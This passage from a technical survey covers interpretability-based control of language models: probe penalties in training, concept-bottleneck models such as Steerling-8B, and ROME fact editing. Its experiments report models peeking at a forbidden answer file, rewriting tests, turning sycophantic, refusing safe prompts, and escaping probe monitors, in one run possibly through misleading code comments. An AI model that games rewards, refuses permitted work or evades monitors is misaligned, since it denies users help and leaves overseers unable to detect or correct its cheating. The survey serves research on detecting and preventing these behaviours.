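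The chest X-ray experiment is closer to practical use. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to recognise the drain instead of the disease. Fel and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,152 X-rays in which the drain and the disease always occurred together. Its accuracy on the group of patients it classified worst was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% after training on balanced data. They then had Claude Opus 5.5, which was given no drain labels, rate how irrelevant each of 120 features was to the disease. They penalised the classifier for relying on directions derived from the features rated most irrelevant. Several versions matched or beat the classifier trained on balanced data.

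Each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient accounts for four percentage points in a single run, and a score slightly above 56% isn't meaningful. The search for shortcuts also had some help, because the instructions mentioned medical equipment and the researchers computed the directions from X-rays already balanced for drains. Still, a language model picked out shortcuts that nobody had listed in advance, including electrode leads and text at the edges of the image.

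### Sycophancy that filtering couldn't remove

The researchers also applied reliance shaping to open language models from the OLMo family, with 7, 13 and 32 billion weights. They used it during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Ordinary DPO made the 7-billion-weight model much more likely to abandon an answer when a user simply insisted that it was wrong. But a judge model found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training examples, and filtering out 30,000 pairs with a probe helped only slightly.

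At all three model sizes, the multiplied version of the penalty kept sycophancy near its level before DPO while preserving nearly all the gains on general benchmarks. Changing $\lambda$ traded sycophancy against those gains, and a search between 0.1 and 1 was enough to find a good value for each model. That makes $\lambda$ easier to calibrate than the steering strength $\alpha$, although each new value requires another training run. Some other versions of the penalty failed, and the researchers have only a tentative explanation.

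### The forbidden answer file

For reward hacking, Fel and colleagues penalised signs of cheating in the model's behaviour, without measuring reliance. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, arithmetic puzzles in which it had to combine numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range containing the target. A file contained the exact target, but the model was told not to open it. It could succeed without the file by learning that the target was always the lowest number in the range.

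The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same puzzle and makes the better ones more likely. The researchers changed the reward of attempt $i$ from $r_i$ to

$$r'_i = r_i - \lambda s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the number of standard deviations by which the attempt's highest probe reading exceeded the group's average. They set $\lambda$ to 0.4 and reduced it for groups whose rewards varied little. At the full setting, a success on the first try normally earns 1. If the model peeked and its reading was 1.5 standard deviations above average, it earns 0.4. An honest success with a reading 0.5 below average earns 1.2.

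Without the penalty, the share of attempts that opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. With it, the model almost stopped opening the file in about the same time, and it eventually solved 96% to 98% of the puzzles without cheating. Leaving the cheating attempts out of the training data worked in only one of three runs.

The researchers then gave the trained models chess puzzles, again with a forbidden file containing the solution. The model trained without the penalty peeked 99% of the time, and those trained with it peeked at most 0.4% of the time. The original model had peeked 30% of the time, so training on arithmetic had raised the rate without the penalty and lowered it with the penalty. This is good evidence that the effect carries over to a new subject, but weaker evidence that it carries over to new ways of cheating, because the chess puzzles offered almost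 exactly the same temptation.

All these models were small, roughly 1/300th the size of the leading systems, according to Booth in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. Thomas Fel told Booth that larger models should represent concepts more cleanly, which would make the readings easier to use. That is a reasonable hope, but in larger models there may also be more ways for training to change the reading without changing the behaviour.

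### How a concept can escape

The main objection to putting a probe's reading in the loss is that training may lower the reading without changing the behavior the probe is meant to detect. If the probe detects cheating, training can lower its reading by making the model cheat less or by changing how the model represents cheating. The second change doesn't require any intention to hide, because the training procedure follows whichever change reduces the loss. It may be worse than doing nothing, since the model still cheats and the monitor that used to catch it no longer works. Booth reports that this risk has made training on probe readings taboo among some researchers.

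Fel and colleagues observed three kinds of escape. In one, a concept moves to a new direction. For example, suppose a probe reads only the first of two numbers. If training changes the representation of cheating from (3, 0) to (0, 3), the reading falls to zero, but later layers still receive the information. The concept moved in this way in the bird experiment when the penalty always used the original direction. When the researchers recalculated the direction every 50 training steps, accuracy on the worst group rose from about 85% to 95%.

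The multiplied penalty also allows a concept to disappear from the layer. This may not matter if the concept is a picture's background, but it would be a serious problem for a concept such as harmfulness, because a model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it.

The most awkward way training can defeat a linear probe is to move the concept into a nonlinear form. Let $u$ be 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, and let $c$ be an unrelated feature that is also 1 or −1. Suppose the layer stores $c$ and the product $cu$. Inputs with the concept then give (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and inputs without it give (1, −1) or (−1, 1). No straight line separates those two pairs of points, so a linear probe can't read the concept. But a later layer can recover it by multiplying the two numbers, because $c \times cu = u$.

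Something similar happened in the bird network when the researchers applied LEACE, an existing method for erasing linearly readable information, at a middle layer. A newly trained linear probe scored 0.59 at that layer (0.5 is guessing), but a nonlinear one scored above 0.98. Linear probes worked again two layers later. The reliance penalties didn't cause this problem at the same layer, where the original probe still scored at least 0.98.

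### Recalibrating the probe

Fel and colleagues reply that engineers can usually recalibrate their probes. A new linear probe can find a concept that has moved, and a nonlinear one can find a concept stored as a product. Most of their evidence from language models concerns the easier case, in which the concept has moved. After the sycophancy training, for example, the original direction's detection score dropped from 0.981 to 0.931, but a newly trained linear probe still had a perfect score.

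Recalibrating during training can make the problem worse. In a small artificial network, the researchers repeatedly recalculated which direction to erase. When they recalculated every 20 steps or less often, the concept kept returning in a form that linear probes could read. When they recalculated every ten steps or more often, the concept moved into a nonlinear form, and the network still used it almost as well as before.

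A new probe also needs labelled examples. For the arithmetic puzzles, the researchers had transcripts from the original model, some with peeking and some without, and ran these through the trained models. This shows whether the trained models still represent the old kind of cheating. A company can't label examples of a kind of cheating it hasn't noticed.

### Frozen copies and live probes

The effect of using a probe in training depends heavily on how the two are connected. If the probe reads a frozen copy of the model, its score depends only on the text, so the model being trained can improve the score only by writing something different. If derivatives flow through the probe into the model being trained, training can improve the score of the same text by changing the activations. Engineers can also let the probe read the current model but pass only its score to the reward. Derivatives then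 no longer flow through the probe, though the activations may still drift.

All three arrangements stopped the peeking. But when derivatives flowed through the probe, the original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, barely above guessing. In the other two arrangements, it stayed between 87% and 90%. New linear probes reached 97% to 98% accuracy in every case.

The researchers found a similar difference when they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, with 7 billion weights, to give fewer harmful answers:

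| Training | Harmfulness (0 to 1) | Safe prompts answered | Original probe's detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Derivatives through the probe | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Score from a frozen copy as reward | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |

The last two rows also differ in how the researchers found the harmfulness direction. But when they used the same kind of probe only as a reward, its detection score stayed at 0.84 to 0.86, so the damage to the monitor does seem to come from the derivatives. After 400 updates with derivatives flowing through it, the original probe scored 0.30, which means it usually ranked harmful answers as safer than harmless ones.

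The frozen copy reduced harm much more, but it made the model refuse one safe prompt in five. On safe prompts that the researchers hadn't used to choose among versions of the model, the share it answered fell from 91% to 67%. With longer training, the answers turned into moralising or repeated refusals, which the frozen copy scored as harmless. A frozen copy protects the reading, but the model can still learn to write useless text that scores well.

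### Results from outside Goodfire

Some independent results are encouraging. Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, trained Phi-4-mini, with 4 billion weights, and Llama-3.2-3B on programming problems while allowing them to rewrite the tests. They extracted a "shortcut" direction from pairs of everyday sentences that had nothing to do with programming. Each solution's score $z$ on that direction, compared with others in its group, then discounted its reward. In the better of two versions, a solution with $z$ above zero earned

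$$r' = r\,(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

and the others kept their full reward. With $\alpha = 2$, a successful cheat that would have earned 3.5 points earns about −1.6 if $z$ is 1.

The discount reduced cheating from 99.9% to 24.9% in Phi-4-mini and from 78.9% to 15.1% in Llama. Blocking the same direction only while the models wrote their answers, as steering does, left cheating at 72.3% and 53.4%. However, the discount gave a negative reward to every successful solution with an above-average score, whether it was honest or not, because $\sigma(z)$ is above 0.5 whenever $z$ is positive. Phi-4-mini solved 12.0% of the test problems after this training, compared with 15.2% when it had no opportunity to cheat during training.

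Wu and Tang adapted their experiment from *Steering RL Training*, a project that Neel Nanda and Josh Engels advised. In that project, Qwen3-4B learned to cheat 79% of the time without any intervention. A penalty based on a probe reduced this to 0% in all three runs, with no derivatives passed through the probe, even though the probe classified only 80% of attempts correctly during training. When the researchers discarded suspicious attempts instead of penalising them, the model still learned to cheat in one run. In failed runs, monitors generally became less accurate during training, and there were tentative signs that the model had learned to hide its cheating with misleading code comments. The researchers had too few failed runs to be sure.

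A Stanford student project shows that a probe can detect correct answers well and still work badly as a reward. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, had solved an arithmetic puzzle. The probe's detection score was 0.98. When they used it to choose the best of 16 answers, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0%. But when they made it the only reward in training, the average probe score rose from 0.45 to 0.99 while the share of correct answers fell from 57% to 32%.

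In a second run, every answer eventually included several stock phrases such as "Let me analyze this step by step", whether or not the arithmetic was right. The probe had learned to associate that style with correct answers, so training reinforced it. The probe read a separate reference copy of the model, which the researchers updated between rounds, and derivatives didn't flow through it. This didn't prevent the problem, because the model had found text that the probe misjudged. When Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the probe's score by the result of an exact check, wrong answers could get almost no reward and accuracy no longer collapsed. Fel and colleagues also kept a reward for reaching the target in their puzzles. It therefore seems much safer to use a probe to adjust a sound reward than to replace one.

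### When the output is enough

If software can check the output directly, a probe may add little. In another small experiment, a model with half a billion weights learned to copy a wrong number from the prompt because a faulty checker accepted it. A probe detected the copying almost perfectly, but comparing the answer with the number in the prompt detected it perfectly. When the experimenter changed the checker so that plain copying no longer earned a reward, the model learned to do the arithmetic. It never produced a disguised version of the cheat, which a probe might have been needed to detect.

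The same doubt applies to Goodfire's puzzles, because a log of opened files would record every peek. Fel and colleagues compared their method with discarding the attempts that peeked, but not with penalising those attempts directly. In *Steering RL Training*, a direct penalty from an exact check kept cheating near 0%, about as low as the probe did, and didn't make the model worse at programming.

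Internal readings are more useful when the output doesn't contain the answer, as with a false claim that is hard to check or a job applicant's gender. On the health website, a dose quoted from a package and one calculated for a particular child might be the same number of millilitres, so the output wouldn't show where the number came from. A penalty on reliance could discourage the calculation by making the number depend less on the child's weight. But Fel and colleagues note that a penalty of finite strength may not enforce a rule exactly, so the operator would still have to measure how often the chatbot breaks it.

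## What changes when human concepts are built into the network?

Fel and colleagues had to find a concept inside a network before they could penalise its use, and sometimes the concept moved during training. Designers can instead give each concept a named place before training starts. In *From Found to Designed*, Shani (2026) argues that language models should generally work this way.

Chen Shani points out that people currently recover concepts from trained models with probes or sparse autoencoders. Nothing in the architecture guarantees that these concepts are stable or useful for control. She wants concepts to be a basic design decision, like the choice of tokens or the attention mechanism. Her paper reports no experiments, but it describes where concepts could be built into a model and the drawbacks of each choice.

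### Where concepts can enter

Shani sorts methods partly by who supplies the concepts. They can come from the model's own representations or from people, for example through a knowledge graph, which is a database of named things and the relations between them. She also sorts methods by the stage at which the concepts enter:

| Stage | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Predicting one shared target for words with the same meaning | Relatively cheap | The architecture stays opaque |
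| Architecture | A layer of named concepts | People can address and edit concepts directly | Requires a more invasive redesign |
| Generation | Following a graph of related facts while answering | Changes the model little | Slower answers |
| After training | A sparse autoencoder | Needs no commitment in advance | Weakest guarantee that the concepts are really there |

Researchers have developed the same ideas at several stages, largely in isolation and under different names, such as "entity injection" and "hallucination verification". Shani notes that no shared benchmark compares them, so nobody can say which stage gives the best control. For an operator who wants direct control, the architecture is the most promising place to start because it could include a component that the operator can set.

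### From knee X-rays to proteins

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues set out the standard design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One part of the network turns the input into scores for named concepts, and another part works out the answer from those scores alone. In one of their examples, the input is a knee X-ray, the concepts include bone spurs, and the answer is the severity of arthritis.

Suppose severity is 1 plus 2 times the score for bone spurs plus the score for a narrowed joint. If the network gives scores of 0.9 and 0.5, the predicted severity is 3.3. A doctor who sees no bone spurs can set that score to 0, and the prediction falls to 1.5. Koh and colleagues found that correcting concepts this way made the predictions more accurate. The doctor doesn't need to know how the network detects bone spurs, because the second part receives only the scores, not the X-ray.

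That restriction also prevents the network from using anything missing from the list. This may be acceptable for knees, but no list covers everything a sentence can mean. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes how later generative models added a channel of unnamed concepts that the network learns for itself, along with a loss that discourages this channel from repeating what the named concepts already contain. The extra channel lets the models generate realistic output, but it also lets information reach that output without passing through the named concepts.

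*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), by Chung-En Sun and colleagues, applied the idea to text. ChatGPT supplied the concepts for each task, such as world, sport, business and technology news for a collection of news stories. In CB-LLM, the version that writes text, unnamed units carry whatever the named ones leave out. A classifier tries to detect the named concepts in the unnamed units, and training changes those units until the classifier fails. This is a sensible precaution, but the bird experiment by Fel and colleagues showed that information can remain usable after a simple classifier stops finding it.

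Control is easier to test on proteins, because software can calculate some of their properties directly from the sequence. Aya Ismail, a co-founder of Guide Labs, led the work on CB-pLM, which generates protein sequences and has a layer of concepts representing such properties. Changing a concept's value moved the corresponding property about three times as far as in the comparison models. This is good evidence that built-in concepts can produce large changes, but a larger change isn't necessarily closer to the amount intended, and "a dose for this child" is much harder to measure than how strongly a protein repels water.

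### Labelling a trillion tokens

In 2026, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights and a much larger set of named concepts. The figures for it below all come from the company.

The model needed training text labeled with concepts, but there was too much text for people to label by hand. Guide Labs therefore split 6.6 million documents into 44 million passages and had a Mistral language model describe each one with short tags, producing about 14 million distinct tags. Software grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning and discarded about 17,000 incoherent clusters. The Mistral model named the rest, and further rounds merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then learned to assign the resulting labels and applied them to about 11 billion passages. The final list has 33,732 labels, most of them for subject matter, such as "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations".

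To check that the names made sense, the company showed people only the words most typical of each concept. They judged that 55% of the word lists they rated formed a recognisable concept and 17% were noise. In a second round, people rated possible names for 34 of the concepts on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing where the names came from and without rating their own. The machine's names averaged 3.98, names written by people 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts 2.72.

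The study supports the names, but an operator also needs the labels to mark the right passages. On text held back from training, a language model rated the relevance of the assigned labels at 2.94 out of 5 on average. The company counted any score of 2 or more as a success, so many labels probably mark passages that only touch on the concept. If a label for medication dosing appears on every news story that mentions a pill, the model will learn a broader concept than the health website's operator wants to control.

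### One concept's share of one word

Most language models write from left to right. Steerling-8B works on blocks of 64 positions, starting with blanks and filling them in over several steps. Guide Labs chose this design partly because a concept usually spans several words. As in an ordinary transformer, each position has a final list of numbers, $h$, from which the output layer calculates the scores of possible tokens. Steerling-8B first divides $h$ into three parts:

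$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon.$$

Here $k_i$ is the activation of named concept $i$, between 0 and 1, and $K_i$ is the direction the model has learned for it. Similarly, $u_j$ and $U_j$ are the activations and directions of 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model learned during training. The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. Because the output layer is linear, named concept $i$ adds exactly $k_i (K_i \cdot W_y)$ to the score of token $y$, where $W_y$ is the token's vector of weights in the output layer.

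Suppose $h$ is (2.8, 0.6) and the token "mg" has $W_y$ = (2, 1), so its score is 6.2. A named concept for medication dosing has direction (2, 1) and activation 0.8, so it contributes 0.8 × (2 × 2 + 1 × 1) = 4. A discovered concept with direction (2, −1) and activation 0.5 contributes 0.5 × (2 × 2 − 1 × 1) = 1.5. The residual is (0.2, 0.3) and contributes the remaining 0.7.

If the operator sets the dosing concept to zero, the score for "mg" falls by exactly 4, to 2.2. A sparse autoencoder can't offer this exactness, because its features only approximate the model's activations. But if the only other candidate is "pharmacist", with a score of 3 that the dosing concept doesn't affect, the chance of "mg" falls from 96% to 31% rather than to zero, and the discovered concept and the residual still raise the score for "mg".

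The software also has to keep the old residual after the change. The residual is $h$ minus the other two parts, so recalculating it would increase it to (1.8, 1.1) and restore the missing 4 points.

### What the training rewards

Four losses shape this division. The ordinary language loss rewards the model for predicting the missing tokens. The concept loss rewards it for recognising labelled concepts, but the labels apply to whole passages and don't say which words express the concept. If $k_t$ is a concept's activation at token $t$, the training software calculates

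$$k_{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

and compares the result with the label. Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 on three tokens give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.78. One strong activation is enough, and the model can choose where to put it.

The reconstruction loss trains the discovered concepts to supply whatever the correct named concepts leave out. In the "mg" example, the correct activation for dosing is 1, so the discovered part should supply (2.8, 0.6) − (2, 1), or (0.8, −0.4). The independence loss penalises correlation between the named and discovered parts, so the discovered part doesn't copy the named one.

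The reconstruction loss limits what a named concept can control. A single direction for dosing can encode that the text is about doses, but not also whether the right number is 5 or 500. Other concepts or the residual have to supply that information.

### What the structure costs

Guide Labs called interpretability a "fixed tax" in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), meaning a small penalty that stays constant as models get larger. The 2026 paper tested this by training ordinary and concept models with a wide range of computing budgets.

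With ten times the computation, the best ordinary left-to-right models reduced their loss by about 13%, compared with 15% for those with concepts. For models that fill in blanks, the reductions were about 11% and 15%. The performance penalty for building in concepts therefore appears to shrink with scale. But the company thinks the smallest concept models did unusually badly because they had to include the whole concept library, which made up about 89% of the weights in the smallest and only 4% in Steerling-8B. That would make the later improvement look faster than it is. The results suggest that the penalty doesn't grow over the range tested, which is encouraging, but they don't show that it is constant.

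Steerling-8B used nearly 250 times as much computation as the largest of these test runs. The company's best formula predicted a loss of 2.61 for it, and the actual loss was slightly worse, at 2.72.

Guide Labs also compared the model with open models of similar size on seven standard tests. MMLU covers general knowledge, and GSM8K covers school mathematics. The last column, calculated from the company's figures, leaves out GSM8K.

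| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of all seven | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.3 |

Steerling-8B's average is about 11% below the mean for the other six models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Its lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K, and it had extra mathematics training late in the process. The models also learned from different data, so the table can't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance. It shows that a model with this structure can be reasonably capable, although all seven models are far behind the leading systems of late 2026.

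### A named part still has to learn to steer

Guide Labs expected a model built around concepts to respond when someone turned one up. After the main training run, it often didn't. About a third of the concepts, mostly rare ones, never became active no matter how far the researchers turned them up.

The researchers added the concept's direction to the residual stream at several earlier layers, as in ordinary steering, and relied on the later layers to carry the effect forward, rather than setting $k_i$ directly. The model was never trained with such additions, so it had not learned to respond to them sensibly.

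They therefore added brief steering practice to the next stage of training, using about 400 million tokens labelled word by word with concepts. The software pushed along a concept's direction and rewarded the model for activating that concept and favouring words typical of it. In a smaller comparison, this practice raised the combined steering score from 1.09 to 1.19 without noticeably lowering the model's scores on other tests. Most of the improvement was in text quality.

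The scores below are averages over 72 random concepts. A language model rated each continuation from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Prompt, before the extra training | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, before the extra training | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after the extra training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

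Steering Steerling-8B produced more of the concept than prompting it did, but prompting gave better text and a slightly higher combined score. The prompt was only the concept's name and description placed before the text, and this version of the model had no training in following instructions. The extra training might also have improved its response to prompts.

The harmonic means also overstate performance, because the company averaged each score across all answers before combining the two. If half the answers scored 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and the other half did the reverse, both averages would be 1 and so would the harmonic mean, even though every answer scored 0 on one of the two measures. When the researchers combined the two scores for each answer before averaging, the result after the extra training was 0.963 instead of 1.148.

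*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports a larger, earlier test with the same weakness. It covered 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. The average concept score rose from 0.015 to 0.783, and the average quality score fell from 1.633 to 1.371. Nguyen takes the harmonic mean of these averages, 0.997, as confirmation that concept and quality were high at the same time, but averages can't show whether the same outputs scored high on both. The judge was a Mistral model with 24 billion weights, and a Mistral model of the same size had tagged the passages and named the concepts. If the tagging model applied a concept to the wrong passages, the judge could make the same error and give Steerling-8B high scores for having learned it.

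Steerling-8B has a useful way to adjust steering strength. The company measures the largest direct effect that each concept's direction has on any token's score, then scales the steering strength to make that effect the same for every concept. If one direction raises the score of the token it affects most by 0.5 per unit of strength and another by 2, a target of 10 gives them strengths of 20 and 5. One setting can then serve thousands of concepts. But the method equalises only this effect, so the amount of each concept in the finished text can still vary.

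### Turning a concept down

To ban a concept, the method pushes in the opposite direction and penalizes the scores of related tokens. When the researchers used a simple penalty to subtract a concept for publishing, words such as "ISBN" became less likely, but the unrelated word "breakpoints" became more likely.

Suppose the publishing direction adds 2 to the score of "ISBN" and −1.5 to that of "breakpoints". Subtracting five times this effect lowers "ISBN" by 10 and raises "breakpoints" by 7.5. Guide Labs' solution is

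$$\ell_y \leftarrow \ell_y - s \cdot \max(0,\; e \cdot W_y),$$

where $\ell_y$ is the token's score, $s$ is the strength of the penalty and $e$ is the concept's direction scaled to length 1. The penalty on "ISBN" stays, and the score of "breakpoints" no longer changes.

This is more specific, but the penalty applies whether or not the concept is active. If "mg" is a typical word for dosing, its score falls every time, even when the chatbot is quoting a package, which the operator allows. The penalty also can't bring the probability to zero. Both sets of steering scores measure how well the model takes up a concept, but how often a suppressed concept reappears matters much more to the health website. The evidence for suppression consists mostly of examples, such as an answer about a landlord who won't return a deposit.

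### Names that carry extra meaning

In Koh's original design, the concepts control the answer because the second part of the network receives no other information. Leakage is information that reaches the output but isn't part of what the named concepts are supposed to mean, and even a single concept can carry it.

An activation can be any number between 0 and 1, so it can store more than yes or no. For example, a "sport" activation might be 0.97 for sports stories about men and 0.91 for sports stories about women. A person would read both as "sport", but later calculations can use the difference to recover gender. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* also uses the example of sport and gender, and points out that the arithmetic would still be exact. Setting "sport" to zero would change the score by the predicted amount, but the label would not fully describe the change, because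 the activation also carried information about gender.

Guide Labs tries to prevent this by sometimes replacing the model's activations with the correct labels during training. The output layer then receives exactly 1 for sport, whoever is playing, so it can't rely on the small differences. An experiment on a smaller model suggests that this helps concepts match their names. A language model rated, from 1 to 5, how well the words most strongly linked to each concept matched its name. The rating climbed to about 3.7 when the researchers kept using the labels half the time, but stalled near 2.6 when they phased them out early. The model's general ability was about the same either way, so ordinary tests would not have shown that the names were less reliable.

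In the final stage of training Steerling-8B, the company phased out the labels, because a model in use has no correct labels. The rating stayed at about 3.8, so the names seem to remain accurate without labels if the model learns them well first.

### Paths around the named concepts

In the 2025 design, the output layer received only the named and discovered concepts. Ismail and colleagues could therefore claim that every prediction had to go through concepts, although most of the concepts had no human name. Steerling-8B adds the residual. The three parts always add up to $h$, so unless somebody changes a concept, the output layer receives exactly what it would have received without a concept layer.

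Guide Labs tried removing the residual from a model with about 1.5 billion weights. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%, and the loss was clearly worse throughout. The company kept the residual because it didn't know how much this drop in performance would grow in a larger model. That seems to conflict with the earlier claim that the drop is small and fixed. Part of the explanation may be that the newer design saves memory by confining all the discovered concepts to 256 dimensions, which leaves much of $h$ to the residual.

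Training discourages reliance on the residual by randomly blanking it, at a rate of 10% in the main run and 30% in the final stage. The company reports that concepts account for 87.6% of the finished model's scores, but that figure combines named and discovered concepts. In the "mg" example, the named concept contributes 4 and the discovered one 1.5 out of 6.2, or 89% together. If these contributions were swapped, the combined share would still be 89%, but setting the named concept to zero would have much less effect.

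Discovered concepts make up three quarters of Steerling-8B's concepts, so by Shani's distinction most are still found rather than designed. An operator can inspect them and guess what they mean, as with a sparse autoencoder, but nobody chose their meanings in advance.

The independence loss is supposed to stop the discovered concepts from carrying the same information as the named ones, but it only penalises linear correlation. Suppose half of all questions are about doses, half come from parents, and neither fact predicts the other. A discovered concept could push towards "mg" when a parent asks about a dose or someone else asks about another subject, and away from it in the other two cases. This push would have no overall correlation with the dosing concept, so the loss would not penalise it. If an operator set the dosing concept to zero, the discovered concept would still push towards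 "mg" whenever a parent asked about a dose.

Guide Labs replies that its output layer is linear, so linear independence is the right property for dividing a score among concepts. That is reasonable for explaining average contributions. A ban needs more, because an average doesn't protect a single case such as the parent's question. The company also says it offers a guarantee about particular explanations and never claimed to make the whole network transparent. It reports the residual's share, which fell in its smaller models as computation increased.

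Ismail and colleagues compared how well probes could detect a concept in different parts of the model. Probes detected concepts better in the named part than in the rest, and this advantage held in larger models. But most of the information could still be available outside the named part, as it would be if a probe scored 0.95 on the named part and 0.85 on the rest.

A direct test would be to set a concept to zero, train new probes (including nonlinear ones) on everything left, and then let determined users try to bring the behaviour back. Nobody outside the company appears to have published such a test of Steerling-8B.

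### Combining concepts

The health website's ban on doses calculated for a particular person involves several concepts at once. Shani warns that making concepts explicit doesn't provide rules for combining them. This is difficult in Steerling-8B because its final layer adds the concepts' contributions together. Turning down the "dosing" concept affects text about doses on packages as well as doses for patients, and turning down "children" affects answers to questions about school lunches. No setting of those two activations changes only the cases in which both concepts occur.

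A separate concept for the combination would solve the problem if the library had one. But the operator would also have to deal with related concepts, because those for children's medicine, pharmacy and body weight could all still push the model towards giving a dose. The company merged nearly identical labels and accepts that some overlap is unavoidable.

Steering towards several concepts at once is simpler, and Nguyen calls it "concept algebra". He contrasts it with methods for ordinary models, in which pushing along two directions may not produce the sum of their separate effects. In Steerling-8B, the effects add exactly at the output layer. But the company's steering method pushes at earlier layers, and the layers in between aren't linear, so the effects aren't guaranteed to add there either. The method also adds the directions together and scales the result to length 1. If two directions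 are equally long and at right angles, each gets only 71% of the push it would have had alone, before the company adjusts the overall strength.

### Whose concepts?

Building human concepts into a network requires deciding where one concept stops and another begins. Shani sees advantages both in having people decide and in leaving it to the model. Concepts people supply are easier to understand, but they may force the model to ignore distinctions it would otherwise have learned. Concepts the model finds for itself may fit the data better but may not match any human idea.

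A language model proposed Steerling-8B's named concepts, and the choice of documents determined which subjects got the most. Science makes up 38% of the concept library and medicine 8%. Guide Labs says this split reflects the training text, not an editorial decision, though choosing that text was itself a decision. Only about eight of the 33,732 labels concern alignment, so someone who wants to control deception or unauthorised action has far fewer named concepts to work with than someone who wants to control algebra.

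Fixing the list of concepts in advance solves one problem with sparse autoencoders, whose features can change between training runs. If Guide Labs retrained its model, concept 12348 would still be called "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations", though the new model might use it differently. Shani suggests testing designed concepts as researchers already test discovered ones, by retraining with different random starting weights and checking what stays the same.

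The health website's operator could ask for a new label, "dose calculated for a particular person". Guide Labs would have to find examples, label them and train the model to recognise the concept and respond to it. The company expects concepts added by fine-tuning to have weaker guarantees than those present from the start, because fine-tuning has to reorganise what the model has already learned. It hopes that people will eventually define and extend these vocabularies themselves. For now, an operator who needs a concept that isn't on the list is in much the same position as with an ordinary model.

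## Can a fact or skill be given one place, so that it can be changed or removed?

Steerling-8B's concept layer lets an operator turn a subject up or down, but the layers below still contain information about it. Suppose regulators lower the daily limit for a medicine from 4 grams to 3, and the health website's operator wants the chatbot to give the new figure. In a database, the operator would change one entry. Researchers have tried to make the same kind of change in a network's weights, at first by searching a trained model for the fact, and more recently by choosing during training where the model will store it.

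### Writing a fact into a finished model

The best-known editing method is rank-one model editing (ROME), which Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). In one demonstration, an edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

ROME treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a lookup table. The neurons' activations on the last token of "Eiffel Tower" are the key, $k_*$, and $Wk_*$ is the value that the MLP adds to the residual stream. The method searches for a new value, $v_*$, that makes the model answer "Rome", and then changes the matrix so that the old key produces it:

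$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{T}}{k_*^{T}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

Here $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and it shifts the change away from the directions most common among those keys. The edit is called "rank-one" because the added matrix is one column of numbers multiplied by one row.

Suppose $C$ is the identity, the key is (1, 0), the old value is (2, 0) and the new value is (0, 3). The edit adds (−2, 3) to the matrix's output for that key. The output for (0, 1), a key at right angles to it, stays the same. But if the key for another Paris landmark is (0.6, 0.8), its value changes too, by 0.6 × (−2, 3), or (−1.2, 1.8). How specific an edit is therefore depends on how much the keys overlap.

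Meng and colleagues chose which layer to edit using causal tracing. They added noise to the tokens of "Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer gave the right answer, then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring the MLP activations in the middle layers at the last token of the name had a strong effect, so the fact appeared to be stored there.

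### Where a fact appears to be and where an edit works

Peter Hase and colleagues tested that inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They traced many facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and edited them at different layers. How strongly a layer restored a fact barely predicted how well an edit there would work. Which layer was edited was a far better predictor of success.

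Editing a layer can change a model's answer even if that layer contributed nothing to the original answer. Suppose a model is choosing between "Paris", with a logit of 10, and "Rome", with a logit of 4. An edit in such a layer can add 8 to the logit for "Rome", which raises its probability to 88%, even though the weights that produced "Paris" haven't changed.

Consistent with this, *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that ROME edits to GPT-2 XL and the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 made later attention layers draw much more than usual on the edited material. A learned mask, which switches off selected weights in the edited layer, removed most of this increase and brought the model's activations closer to what they were before the edit. The mask also worked on edits by MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each change over several layers. If one mask can counteract many edits, the edits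 probably override old facts in a common way, and somebody with access to the weights may be able to undo them.

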